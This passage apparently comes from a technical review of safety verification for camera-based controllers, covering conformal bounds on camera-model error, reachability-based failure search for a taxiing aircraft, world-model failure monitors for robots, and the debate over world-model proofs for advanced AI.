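In December 2025, Geng and colleagues applied the trajectory method to the difference between the camera model and the camera, in the first version of their work on camera models without latents. Their theorem covers a single random run, which is the kind of guarantee conformal prediction supports. The "real" camera was the program that rendered images for the simulated tasks, so the guarantee still doesn't extend to a physical camera.

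They calculated a 95% limit for each task and widened the final reachable set by that amount. No cell passed that simulation had shown to be unsafe, but fewer safe cells passed:

| Task | 95% limit on the discrepancy | Safe cells confirmed without it | Safe cells confirmed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.022 | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 92.9% | 64.6% |
| CartPole | 0.093 | 85.2% | 13.0% |

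The CartPole result drops sharply because the limit is large compared with the requirement. The pole has to stay within 12 degrees of vertical, or 0.209 radians. After subtracting the limit of 0.093, the verifier has to prove that the pole stays within 0.116 radians, or 6.7 degrees. Part of this loss is avoidable, because the discrepancy adds up the differences in all the state variables and the method then allows for the whole sum in each variable. An error in the cart's position therefore also counts against the pole's angle. A separate limit for the angle could be smaller.

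Geng and colleagues describe the lost cells as a consequence of rigour and explain that CartPole amplifies small modelling errors. The 2026 revision omits this step. It claims certificates only for the system with the camera model and lists a statistical link to the real system as future work.

### Searching for failures

Another approach is to search for failures directly, without trying to prove that there are none. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) does this for an aircraft that taxis by camera, with the same steering gains as in Katz and colleagues' runway study. The images come directly from a flight simulator, not from a model of the camera, and cover three times of day under clear or overcast skies.

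Chakraborty and colleagues give each starting state a value, the aircraft's smallest margin to the runway's edge during the next ten seconds. A value of zero or less means the aircraft leaves the runway. Simulating a run from each of a million starts would take about 70 days, because every step requires drawing an image, running the image network and processing its estimates. They instead draw one image per sampled state and record the policy's action. An equation from control theory relates each state's value to those of its neighbours under that action, and they train a network to satisfy it. The whole calculation took about 15 hours. An earlier version, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022), used a grid of states, which limited how many environmental conditions it could include.

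The search found that from certain starting states in the morning, the image network mistakes a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line and steers the aircraft off the runway. A constraint on position and heading would not suggest this failure. At night the marking is too dark to cause this error, and the aircraft taxis safely from the same state. From other starting states, the darkness hides the centre line, and only the night run fails. Clouds made little difference because the system averages neighbouring pixels before the network receives the image.

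A learned camera model would reveal the morning failure only if it generated the side marking in the right place. Katz and colleagues' model doesn't take position along the runway as an input, so any marking that appears at only one point on the runway would have to come from the latent variables.

The search is more trustworthy when it finds a failure than when it doesn't. Chakraborty and colleagues can confirm a suspected failure by running the simulator from that state, just as one can confirm a Sat answer by running the policy. But a positive value that the network assigns to a state may be wrong, because the network only approximates the solution of the equation.

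They also use the results to train a failure detector, which flags dangerous images so that a fallback controller can take over. A conformal threshold, set on dangerous images only, limits the share of such images that the detector misses. This guarantee applies to single images, not to runs. It also relies on "dangerous" and "safe" labels from the approximate network, so the detector can inherit that network's mistakes.

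Ward and colleagues monitor a robot for failures while it operates. They train a world model on successful runs only, to predict the robot's next camera images and the uncertainty of each prediction. High uncertainty then suggests that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation. They smooth the uncertainty over time, use its maximum as the run's score, and set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction on other successful runs.

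In a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot, the world model's uncertainty was generally higher when the block was recoloured or its friction was reduced. The method's reported detection rate across all failures was 3.8% higher than that of the next-best learned method, and it used about a twentieth as many trainable parameters. The threshold limits false alarms on successful runs but doesn't limit missed failures. If the world model's uncertainty stays low during a failure, no alarm is triggered.

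This work's stated contributions are a monitor that recognises failures on a robot and a dataset of robot runs. Recognising failures on a robot does not test whether failures predicted by a world model also occur in real systems, though Akinwande and colleagues cite the work as evidence that they do.

### World models for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes certifying advanced AI systems with a similar kind of proof. A verifier would show that the system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong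 guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model need not be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the domain in question. That answer is reasonable, and the braking proofs rely on the same idea, since they model only one car and one obstacle. But nobody has proved that even their model, with two state variables and a simulated camera, is detailed enough. A narrower domain makes the model easier to test, but evidence that it matches the world must still come from outside the proof.
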